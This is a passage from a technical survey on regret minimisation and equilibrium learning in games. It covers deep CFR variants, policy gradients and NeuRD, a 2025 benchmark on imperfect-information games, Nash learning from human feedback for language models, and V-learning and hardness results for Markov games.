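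The networks predict advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. An advantage is how much better an action is than the current strategy once the player has reached the information set. The counterfactual regret is the advantage multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. That probability can differ by many orders of magnitude between information sets, which makes counterfactual regrets hard for a network to learn. Estimating advantages also removes the importance weights for moves before the information set, leaving only those for later moves.

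Summing advantages changes how much each round counts. If an opponent bets with half of its hands in one round and 1% of them in another, CFR gives the first round 50 times as much weight when the player learns how to respond to a bet, whereas a sum of advantages weights the two rounds equally. Xu and colleagues describe the method as a form of weighted CFR, but the theorem for plain CFR does not cover weights that vary in this way, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

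The experiments measured exploitability on eight games, ranging from Kuhn poker to a six-card version of Goofspiel with almost a million positions. Each method was run four times, for ten million games per run. Both new methods converged faster than DREAM and outcome-sampled Deep CFR in most of the games. Removing the advantages, the discounting and prediction, or the baselines made VR-DeepPDCFR+ worse.

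For flop hold'em, they increased training to 100 million games and then had each program play 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents with different styles. The average winnings, in a game with bets of 100 chips, were:

| Method | Chips per hand |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

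The new methods' lead is large, since professionals consider five chips per hand significant. But beating rule-based opponents does not show that a method has low exploitability, and Xu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in flop hold'em. They also tuned their own methods' discount settings to minimise exploitability, but took most settings for the other methods from earlier work. They did not test ESCHER, so it is unclear whether the discounted methods would beat it in long games, where importance weights cause the most trouble.

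## Are policy gradient methods regret minimisers?

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a strategy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the player's expected payoff. They are standard tools of deep reinforcement learning, and they need neither a table of regrets nor an average strategy. Their updates contain the same regrets as CFR's but weight them differently, which is why the ordinary version is not a no-regret algorithm. Policy gradient methods that keep strategies sufficiently random have nonetheless beaten deep versions of fictitious play and CFR in the largest comparison so far.

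### Advantages and counterfactual regrets

In terms of value functions, the advantage of action a at information set I is A(I, a) = Q(I, a) − V(I). If J is the player's expected payoff and σ its strategy, the gradient of J is

$$\nabla J=\sum_I\pi(I)\sum_a A(I,a)\,\nabla\sigma(I,a),$$

where π(I) is the probability that a game reaches I. Following the gradient therefore raises the probability of actions with positive advantage. A program doesn't need to compute π(I). It plays games with the current strategies, which visit each information set about as often as the formula requires. In actor-critic methods, a second network (the critic) estimates the values.

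Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, relate these advantages to CFR. By Bayes' rule, a player who has reached I is in position h with probability

$$\Pr(h\mid I)=\frac{\pi_i(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h'\in I}\pi_i(h')\,\pi_{-i}(h')}=\frac{\pi_{-i}(h)}{B(I)},\qquad B(I)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h).$$

The player made the same moves on the way to every position in I, so its own probability $\pi_i$ cancels. Averaging payoffs with these weights gives the counterfactual value divided by B(I), and so

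$$A(I,a)=\frac{r(I,a)}{B(I)} .$$

The denominator B(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to I. In the Kuhn poker example of the previous section, player 1 has the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. Calling earns 0 on average and folding earns −1. The current strategy chooses each half the time, so it earns −1/2, and calling has an advantage of 1/2. The counterfactual regret of calling was 1/12 and B(I) is 1/6, so dividing the regret by B(I) also gives 1/2.

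The identity requires perfect recall, since otherwise $\pi_i$ would not cancel. It also requires a positive probability of reaching I and exact values for the players' current strategies. A critic that lags behind a changing opponent gives only an approximation.

### Why the identity does not give low regret

The identity holds within a single round, but regret adds up over many. In each round the gradient weights the advantage by π(I), which is the product of $\pi_i(I)$ and B(I). The factor B(I) cancels the denominator in the identity and leaves

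$$\pi(I)\,A(I,a)=\pi_i(I)\,r(I,a).$$

The policy gradient includes the player's own probability $\pi_i(I)$ of reaching information set $I$ as a factor, which CFR leaves out. In the second round of the Kuhn example, player 1 always bets with the Queen, so the policy gradient for the decision after checking is zero.

Low weighted regret doesn't imply low unweighted regret. Suppose a player reaches an information set with probability 0.1 in odd rounds, when calling has a counterfactual regret of 1, and with probability 0.2 in even rounds, when the regret is −0.5. The regrets weighted by these probabilities are 0.1 and −0.1, which cancel, but the unweighted total grows by 0.5 every two rounds.

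Srinivasan and colleagues originally overlooked this problem. Their paper gave a regret bound of order √T for tabular policy gradients, and a later correction added a term that can grow in proportion to T. They also analysed a version that improves the value at each information set separately. This version removes the player's own probability but divides by B(I), which also varies between rounds, so it has the same problem. They tried to repair the theorem but found sequences of regrets for which the argument fails, though they do not know how often such sequences occur in real games.

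In their experiments on Kuhn and Leduc poker, the current strategies of several actor-critic variants nevertheless came close to equilibrium. In two-player Leduc poker, NFSP was faster at first, but the better variants caught up. All the variants used an entropy bonus, an extra reward for playing unpredictably, which turned out to matter in later work. A bonus of size 0.1 worked best in every game.

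### Slow recovery under softmax

A second problem appears even in normal-form games, where there are no reach probabilities. Neural networks usually represent a strategy by giving each action a number y(a), its logit, and choosing a with probability σ(a) proportional to $e^{y(a)}$. This is the softmax function. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the policy gradient update for these logits as

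$$y(a)\leftarrow y(a)+\eta\,\sigma(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u],$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\bar u$ that of the current strategy. The factor σ(a) comes from differentiating the softmax. If a player has almost abandoned an action, this factor is close to zero, and the action's logit barely moves when its payoff improves.

Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) drops the factor:

$$y(a)\leftarrow y(a)+\eta\,[u(a)-\bar u].$$

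After many rounds, each action's logit is η times its total payoff, minus a term that is the same for all actions and cancels in the softmax. The algorithm is therefore exactly Hedge and has the same regret bound.

Suppose the row player of the two-by-two game chooses Top with probability 0.01, and the column player chooses each column half the time, so that Top is better than Bottom by 0.5. The current strategy earns 0.495 less than Top and 0.005 more than Bottom. With η = 0.1, the policy gradient raises Top's logit by 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.000495 and lowers Bottom's by the same amount, so the log-odds of Top rise by 0.00099. NeuRD raises them by 0.05, about 50 times as much. If the column player doesn't change its strategy, Top needs this many rounds to reach a probability of 1/2:

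| Initial probability of Top | Softmax policy gradient | NeuRD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 130 | 44 |
| 0.01 | about 1,080 | 92 |
| 0.001 | about 10,100 | 138 |

NeuRD's recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the initial probability, while the policy gradient's grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

Hennes and colleagues measured the effect of this on regret in repeated matching pennies. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner, which sees the payoffs of all its actions, wins by matching. With two actions, the policy gradient's regret grew roughly as √T. When they added a third action that always loses, its regret grew in proportion to T, even though they tuned the step size separately for each T. Hedge's regret stayed constant. After the opponent switches to tails, the learner has to raise the probability of an action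 it rarely plays, and meanwhile the third action also regains some probability.

In extensive-form games, NeuRD has a regret guarantee if it runs inside CFR. Each advantage is then multiplied by B(I) to recover the counterfactual regret, which makes the algorithm CFR with Hedge at every information set. The guarantee applies to the tabular version with full updates. The neural version samples games from the current strategies, so it visits an information set less often when the player's own moves rarely lead there. This reintroduces the unwanted factor $\pi_i(I)$.

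Sampling actions also makes NeuRD noisier. A player that learns only from the action it took must divide by that action's probability, as Exp3 does. In the policy gradient, the factor σ(a) cancels this division, but NeuRD has no such factor. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) attributes NeuRD's higher variance to the uncancelled division and proposes a capped correction that lies between the two methods. A critic that estimates every action's value avoids the division, but its errors then enter the update.

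With such critics, Hennes and colleagues compared the two rules on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and reversed the sign of all payoffs at intervals to test how fast the learners adapted. NeuRD reached lower exploitability in all three games and depended less on the strength of regularisation. Both learners used reward transformation to make their current strategies converge, so NeuRD's no-regret property alone does not explain these results.

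### The 2025 benchmark

By 2025, researchers had spent a decade building specialised algorithms for games with hidden information, partly because they believed that ordinary policy gradients fail there. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, proposed that this belief was wrong. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) had already worked well with neural networks, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known policy gradient method, has counterparts to all three terms of MMD's update. PPO improves payoff, can include an entropy bonus that acts much like a uniform magnet, and clips its objective to discourage large policy changes. Rudolph and colleagues hypothesised that well-tuned policy gradient methods like these would match or beat deep algorithms that build on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

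Double oracle keeps a collection of strategies. In each round, it computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these strategies, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. Its deep version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains each best response by reinforcement learning.

To test the hypothesis, Rudolph and colleagues needed games that were large enough to challenge a neural network but small enough for exact exploitability. Earlier papers had mostly used small games such as Leduc poker, or had played programs against each other, which can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The benchmark has five larger games:

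| Game | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In the four board games, players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

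The exploitability program represents a strategy by the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves. If the vectors x and y contain these probabilities for the two players, the expected payoff is $x^\top My$, where M is the payoff matrix. The program first computes My, which gives the value of each of player 1's sequences against player 2's strategy. It then finds player 1's best response by working backwards from the last decisions and choosing the best action at each information set, and does the same for player 2. M is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed and divides the work among processor threads. One evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The paper halves the gap between the two best-response values, so an exploitability of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game.

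Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD. The others were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD, which combines reward transformation with NeuRD and was used in DeepNash. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

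The policy gradient methods did best, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly except for some runs in ordinary dark hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a learner does not need to randomise well. In abrupt dark hex, PSRO's median exploitability over the 50 settings was 1. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

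The policy gradient methods were still far from solving these games. In a check of the MMD program, approximate exploitability in abrupt dark hex was about 0.20 after 10 million steps, so an opponent exploiting it could win about 60% of games. Discounted CFR, which uses the complete rules, reached about 0.001 after 512 iterations. The benchmark supports policy gradients as model-free methods, but not as replacements for CFR when a program can traverse the whole game.

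### How much depends on tuning?

The entropy bonus made a large difference. On average, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability, which agrees with the best value of 0.1 in the 2018 poker experiments. The defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries are lower, ranging from 0 to 0.01, so researchers who used PPO as a baseline with its usual settings would have found that it performed badly.

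The comparison may also be unfair. The search for good settings started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work on MMD had found effective in games of this kind. For NFSP, most starting values came from an example for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. The search mostly multiplied each starting value by between 1/8 and 8, so it could have missed good settings outside that range. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that all the algorithms seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. When they gave PSRO 20 times as much training for each best response, it did worse.

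The choice of games and algorithms also limits the comparison. Four of the five games are closely related, and a single algorithm represents each of the older families. DREAM and the discounted networks of the previous section were not included. ESCHER did poorly here but had earlier beaten DREAM and NFSP, so its ranking may depend heavily on the implementation and training budget.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later answered part of the objection about outdated components by using PPO to learn best responses in NFSP and PSRO, instead of the benchmark's Q-learning. Both still often converged more slowly than the regularised policy gradient methods. The study also replaced NeuRD with PPO inside R-NaD and left the reward transformation unchanged. This could make R-NaD worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but it removed much of R-NaD's disadvantage in larger games. R-NaD's weak results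 in the benchmark are therefore not evidence against reward transformation itself. They also show that NeuRD's better regret guarantee in the tabular setting does not make it the better optimiser for a large network.

### Moving the reference, and what the proofs cover

Like reward transformation, NashPG moves the reference to remove the bias that a fixed one leaves. Player i maximises

$$\mathbb E[\text{payoff}]-\mu\,\mathbb E_I\big[\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_i(I)\,\|\,\rho_i(I))\big],$$

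where ρ is the reference strategy and the second average is over the information sets that the players visit. After a fixed number of policy gradient updates, the current strategy becomes the new reference.

The supporting theorem concerns an idealised version that solves each regularised game exactly. If $\hat z$ is the solution with reference ρ and z* is a Nash equilibrium, then

$$D(z^*,\rho)\;\ge\;D(z^*,\hat z)+D(\hat z,\rho),$$

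where D is the sum of the two players' divergences. Every change of reference thus brings play closer to equilibrium by at least the distance between the old reference and the new one, and the process stops only at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-by-two game with μ = 1 and a uniform reference, the divergence from equilibrium is 0.040 at first and 0.016 after one stage, and the solution lies 0.024 from the reference.

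The theorem gives no convergence rate. With this divergence, it also requires an equilibrium in which every complete plan has positive probability. Even Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, since a player with the King should never fold. NashPG departs further from the theory by measuring divergence at each information set instead of over complete plans, and by stopping each stage early. Yu and colleagues state that NashPG has no convergence guarantee.

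In their experiments, NashPG reached lower exploitability than MMD, R-NaD, NFSP and PSRO in Leduc poker and the abrupt versions of dark hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, and similar exploitability in Kuhn poker. In head-to-head matches at two-player no-limit hold'em, it beat MMD by an average of 0.111 ± 0.023 per game. Its leads over MMD in liar's dice and Battleship were smaller than one standard deviation. NashPG needs tuning because too little regularisation lets sampling noise disrupt learning and too much slows learning down. Zhang and Stella also built an actor-critic version of their Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, which needs no reference, and restored the counterfactual weights in it.

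*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves convergence for a policy gradient method that learns from sampled games. Its algorithm, QFR, keeps the factor $\pi_i(I)$ and works with the counterfactual value multiplied by it, which a program can estimate from ordinary play without importance weights. QFR controls the effects of this factor by making players explore enough to reach every information set. It also uses lower learning rates for earlier decisions, so that the values of later ones have time to settle, and adds a penalty that depends on both players' strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, at least one of the strategy pairs it produces comes close to the equilibrium of the regularised game. This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, and reaching a Nash equilibrium also requires reducing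 the penalty.

### Language models in a preference game

Regularised self-play is also used to train language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score each response, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses. Scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained equally on all pairs gives the three responses the same score, so always answering A looks optimal, although two thirds of people prefer C.

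Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the comparison as a game in which two players each write a response to the same prompt. A player's payoff is the probability P(y ≻ y′) that people prefer its response y to the other player's response y′. The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. At equilibrium, a model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. In the example, the equilibrium model gives each response a third of the time.

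This game avoids one of the difficulties of poker because B(I) never changes during training. A player sees only the prompt and its own words while writing, so B(I) is the probability of the prompt. Advantages and counterfactual regrets therefore differ only by a constant factor at each point in the text.

The update, Nash-MD, first mixes the current model $x^t$ with a reference model r, usually the model before this stage of training, and then improves on the mixture:

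$$\tilde x^t(y)\propto x^t(y)^{1-\eta\mu}\,r(y)^{\eta\mu},\qquad x^{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde x^t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\tilde x^t)} .$$

Nash-MD resembles magnetic mirror descent, except that the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the reference model instead of the current model alone. With exact preferences and decreasing step sizes, the divergence of the last iterate from the regularised equilibrium falls as 1/T, where T is the number of steps. For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact step with a policy gradient and tested the method on summarising text, with a larger language model as the judge. Training against a mixture that stayed close to the current model worked best and beat ordinary training with a reward model. Training only against the reference model did much worse.

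Later methods mostly changed the update. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Yue Wu and colleagues in 2024, approximates Hedge, so its theory covers the average of all models, but its users deploy the last one. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers and the score is corrected for their length. In 2025, Xiaohang Tang and colleagues raised this to 35.4% by adding a penalty for departing from the reference model. Iterative Nash policy optimisation, which also includes such a penalty, had reached 42.6%, but it started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the results are not directly comparable. A win rate against one fixed opponent is also a poor measure of exploitability.

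Work in 2025 also improved the theory. Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues proved that, when preferences are known exactly, the last iterate of a method that takes a trial step before each update approaches the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast. COMAL, from Yixin Liu and colleagues, replaces the reference model with the latest solution, as NashPG does, and in theory converges to the equilibrium of the original preference game. In their tests, it won more than 60% of comparisons with each competing training method when all started from Llama 3, and more than 56% when all started from Qwen2.5.

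## What changes when actions also move the game to new states?

When opponents in a Markov game change their policies, a player's rewards and transitions both change. Achieving low regret still leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, but is much harder than in a normal-form game. V-learning, a model-free method, reaches equilibrium without low regret.

Most of the results below concern games with S states, played in episodes of H steps. A Markov policy chooses actions based only on the current state and step, while a history-dependent policy can also use what happened earlier in the episode. Regret compares a player's total reward over T episodes with what the best fixed policy would have earned.

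### Why a learner at every state is not enough

As in poker, a player has too many policies to run Hedge over all of them. Even with two actions, ten states and ten steps, a player has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies. Running a small learner at every state, as CFR does at every information set, can fail.

Suppose a player first turns left or right. Either turn may lead to the same room, where the player chooses X or Y. Otherwise the episode ends and the player gets nothing. The opponent alternates between two policies, with these effects:

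| | Left reaches the room | Right reaches the room | X pays | Y pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Odd episodes** | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| **Even episodes** | 10% | 90% | 0 | 1 |

If the player makes both choices at random, it reaches the room half the time and averages 0.25 per episode. X and Y do equally well in the room, and given how the player behaves there, so do left and right. Neither local learner has any regret, yet always turning left and choosing X would have earned 0.45.

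For a player who turns left, what happens in the room in odd episodes matters nine times as much as in even ones. For a player who turns right, it is the other way round, and a single learner in the room cannot use both weightings. In general, let $d_t(\tau)$ be the probability that an alternative policy μ produces the history τ against the opponents' policies in episode t. With rewards in place of costs, Yorulmaz and colleagues write the regret for not having used μ as

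$$\sum_t\sum_\tau d_t(\tau)\sum_a\big[\mu(a\mid\tau)-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_t(s,a),$$

where s is the state at the end of τ and $\pi_t$ is the policy the player used. The weights $d_t$ shift whenever the opponents change their policies, and the player does not know them. Running a learner for every history would restore CFR's guarantee, because the game would then be a tree, but the number of histories grows exponentially with H.

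### Low regret against arbitrary opponents

Better algorithms cannot remove this difficulty if the opponents may do anything. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a player who does not see its opponent's actions. They prove that for any algorithm there is a game in which its regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^HT},\,T\},$$

so the average regret cannot start to fall until there have been about $2^H$ episodes. With 20 steps, this is about a million.

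The game works like a combination lock. At each step there are at most two states, and only one of them lies on the path to the reward. The right action depends on the state and on one bit of a secret code that stays the same in every episode. The opponent draws new random bits each episode to decide which states lie on the path, so the transitions look random and give the player no information. The player can learn only from the reward at the end, which it gets by guessing all H bits correctly.

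Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) show in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that seeing the opponent's actions does not help enough. An opponent with a memory can create the same problem in a game with one state. For example, it could choose an action that rewards the player at the last step only if the player's earlier moves match a secret sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that regret against the best Markov policy can be of order min{T, $2^H$} even if the opponent uses one fixed history-dependent policy. The bound is only a factor of H smaller if the opponent has no memory but picks one of H Markov policies at random before each episode. The player must then guess which policy it is facing, much like guessing a hidden state.

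If opponents reveal their whole policy after each episode, a player can keep regret against the best Markov policy to order √T, times a factor polynomial in the size of the game. But Liu and colleagues prove that keeping regret low remains computationally hard, even if the player also knows the rules. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) had already connected learning a best response to a history-dependent opponent with "learning parity with noise", the problem of finding which hidden bits determine a noisy yes-or-no answer. Researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem.

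A player can still aim for the value of a zero-sum game. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall from this value is of order $T^{2/3}$, however many actions the opponents have. This goal is much weaker. In the one-state game with the secret code, for example, the value is 0 because the opponent never has to be generous, so a player can meet the goal without finding the code.

### V-learning

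In self-play, the opponents are other learners, not adversaries trying to thwart the player. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses this to turn any suitable bandit algorithm into a method for Markov games. Each player runs the same procedure independently and sees only the states and its own actions and rewards.

For each state s and step h, the player keeps a bandit algorithm, a count of its visits and a value estimate $V_h(s)$. The estimates start at the highest possible value, H + 1 − h for rewards between 0 and 1. On its t-th visit, the player draws an action from the bandit algorithm, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. It then updates

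$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

and sets $V_h(s)$ to the result or to the highest possible value, whichever is smaller. Finally, it reports the loss

$$\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{H}$$

to the bandit algorithm for the action it took.

Suppose H = 3 and the player visits a state at step 2 for the fourth time. The state's current estimated value is 1.4, the reward is 0.5, the next state's estimated value is 0.6 and the bonus β is 0.2. Since α is 4/7, the new estimate is 3/7 × 1.4 + 4/7 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 1.34. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of (3 − 0.5 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.63.

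The bonus, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, keeps the estimates optimistic, so actions that lead to rarely visited states appear to have low losses and the player explores them. The step size gives recent visits more weight than a plain average would, because the value estimates for later steps improve during learning.

### From the learning history to an equilibrium

V-learning outputs a policy that mixes policies from past episodes, rather than its last policy or a simple average. To play it, the players pick one of the T episodes at random and look up their visits to the current state before that episode. They choose one of these visits, with higher probabilities for later ones, and use the policy from that visit for one step. At the next state, they again choose among past visits, using the records as they stood in the episode of the visit they just chose. After four visits in the example,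 the probabilities from the earliest visit to the latest are 0.03, 0.11, 0.29 and 0.57.

These are also the weights of the four visits in the value estimate, so apart from the bonus, the estimate averages to the reward the output policy would earn. The bandit algorithm guarantees low regret with the same weights, so no single action at that state would have done much better. Adding up these local regrets backwards from the last step bounds what a player could gain by deviating. Even a player who found out which episode the others were using would gain little, because the others draw again at the next step.

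If A is the largest number of actions any player has, the number of episodes needed for an error of ε is, without logarithms:

| Equilibrium | Games | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Two-player zero-sum | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Coarse correlated | Any | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Correlated | Any | H⁵SA²/ε² |

To reach a correlated equilibrium, the bandit algorithm must have low swap regret, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by A. Every method needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes in some game, so the first two results are within a factor of H² of the best possible.

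None of these bounds depends on the number of joint actions. Ten players with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions, and a Q-learning method that keeps an estimate for each would have to try them all in every state. V-learning keeps one value per state and step, and uses bandit algorithms to choose each player's actions. Each algorithm has only ten actions to try, and its regret guarantee holds however the other nine players behave.

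To play a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, all players must draw the same past visits, so they need a shared random seed before play begins, though not during learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, they can draw independently. Jin and colleagues also give a version for these games that outputs Markov policies, which are easier to store than a whole learning history.

### Stationary and nonstationary equilibria

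When a game has no fixed end, the players may prefer a stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities every time a state occurs. A nonstationary Markov policy may also depend on the step. In a Markov decision process, which has only one player, stationary policies are easy to learn. For games with several players, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, found a sharp difference in how hard the two kinds of policy are to learn.

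Finding a nonstationary coarse correlated equilibrium is easy if the rules are known. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the 47th carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a program can ignore them. At the last remaining step, it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of a normal-form game for each state. It then adds the resulting values to the rewards one step earlier, solves the normal-form games there, and continues backwards to the first step.

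An algorithm can't compute a stationary policy by working backward from a last step, because there is no last step. The values of future states depend on the same action probabilities that the algorithm is trying to choose. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player games with a constant approximation error and a discount factor of 1/2. In the games they use, only one player acts in each state. There are no simultaneous moves to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

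The proof uses generalised circuits, the systems of variables and gates from the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. A player's probability of choosing one of two actions represents a variable, and rewards and transitions enforce the gates. The proof covers "perfect" equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy from any starting state. For equilibria that must meet this condition only for the game's own starting distribution, hardness with a constant error depended on the conjecture, which OpenAI has since proved.

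Allowing correlation does not make stationary equilibria easy to find, even when the players act simultaneously. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, even with two actions per player and a fixed discount factor.

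Learning a nonstationary equilibrium takes more work than computing one, because the players must also find and reach every important state. SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, keeps a collection of policies that reach the states found so far and treats all other states as if they gave the maximum reward. In each stage, it uses these policies to reach each step in turn, from last to first, and runs new bandit algorithms there. It stops when the resulting policy no longer leads to new states with significant probability.

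SPoCMAR needs about $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, which is polynomial. When H, S and A are all 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁷ episodes, compared with 10⁹ for V-learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out SPoCMAR's advantage, which is that its policy depends only on the state and step, while V-learning's also depends on the history. The players need shared random numbers during learning as well as afterwards.

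### Why independent learners cannot keep regret low

V-learning's bandit algorithms have low regret at each state and step, but the sequence of policies that a player uses during learning may not. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret for this sequence in every game, even in self-play, where the lower bounds for arbitrary opponents do not apply.

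This is because a deviating player can learn during an episode. In the earlier variant of rock-paper-scissors, players who took turns playing scissors against the other's paper averaged 0 and had zero regret. Suppose each episode now has ten rounds, and they switch only between episodes. A player could open with rock, see what the other is playing, and win the remaining nine rounds, gaining 9 per episode on average.

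Foster and colleagues apply this idea to an arbitrary two-player normal-form game, repeated many times within each episode. Suppose learning has produced T pairs of independent Markov policies with low regret for both players. A deviating player does not know which pair is in use, but it can give more weight to the policies that best predict the opponent's moves. After a number of rounds that grows with log T, its predictions are good enough to play near-best responses. Because regret is low, neither player can gain much this way, so some pair must come close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game in at least one round. A program can find that round by checking them all.

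An efficient learning algorithm would therefore find Nash equilibria efficiently, which is impossible unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This result holds even if a central program knows the game and chooses both players' policies.

If the players may use history-dependent policies, they can threaten to punish anyone who deviates, so the argument no longer works. The proof then needs a third player, who advises one of the others to switch to a particular action. The adviser receives whatever that player would gain by switching, and the advised player loses the same amount. The adviser can always secure a payoff of at least 0, so punishment does not work against it. This version also assumes that PPAD problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. It is not known whether two players with history-dependent policies can keep regret low, and in repeated two-player games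 threats do make Nash equilibria easy to compute.

When a game has many players and unknown rules, the obstacle is also statistical. Foster and colleagues prove, without any complexity assumption, that in some Markov games with m players, the number of samples needed for every player to have low regret is exponential in m. Normal-form games do not require this many samples.

V-learning avoids these results because its output is not an average of a short list of independent policies. It makes a new draw at every step, so writing the output as such an average could take as many as $T^{THS+1}$ policies. However, if PPAD problems are hard, the policies the players use while learning cannot have low regret in every game. This would matter to a company whose program earns real money during training, but it may not matter to someone who trains a program in a simulator.

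### Learning more slowly at earlier steps

Polynomial time is out of reach, but players may not need exponential time. Yorulmaz and colleagues give a method for discounted games that keeps players' regret low in quasi-polynomial time, even against history-dependent deviations. The players are radically uncoupled and share no random numbers.

Each player runs an optimistic learner at every state and step, with a learning rate proportional to

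$$T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

The rate is lowest at the first step and rises towards the last. With two steps and 10,000 episodes, $T^{-\alpha_h}$ is 0.005 at the first step and 0.27 at the second. In the room example, the problem was abrupt changes in how often each turn led to the room. If policies at early steps change slowly, the chances of reaching later states also change slowly, and the learners at those states can adapt in time.

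With full feedback, the average play after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each comes within order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium. For one step this is $T^{-3/4}$, the rate that Syrgkanis and colleagues proved for normal-form games. For ten steps, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. In a discounted game with target error ε, the players can ignore everything after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), so the number of episodes needed is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. The method is still impractical, since with a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it uses 51 steps and the bound is well over 10⁵¹ episodes.

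Players who see only their own trajectories can repeat the same policies for a block of episodes and estimate the values from the results. This version requires every state to have some minimum chance of occurring whenever all players explore a little. V-learning does not need this condition. In tests on four small games, the amount a player could gain by deviating shrank with both kinds of feedback.

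Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that polynomial time is impossible in the discounted case. Foster and colleagues' proof uses long episodes, but discounting makes late steps almost worthless. Only about log n steps matter, where n is the number of actions in the repeated game, so a deviating player can identify the others' policies only to within a constant error. A proof for the discounted case must therefore rely on the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium with constant error, for which the main evidence is ETH for PPAD. Yorulmaz and colleagues state this hypothesis in the strict form that the new algorithms for 3-SAT contradict. But they use it only to invoke Rubinstein's theorem, which needs only the weaker form, so their result still holds if the weaker form is true.

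### Faster rates with full feedback

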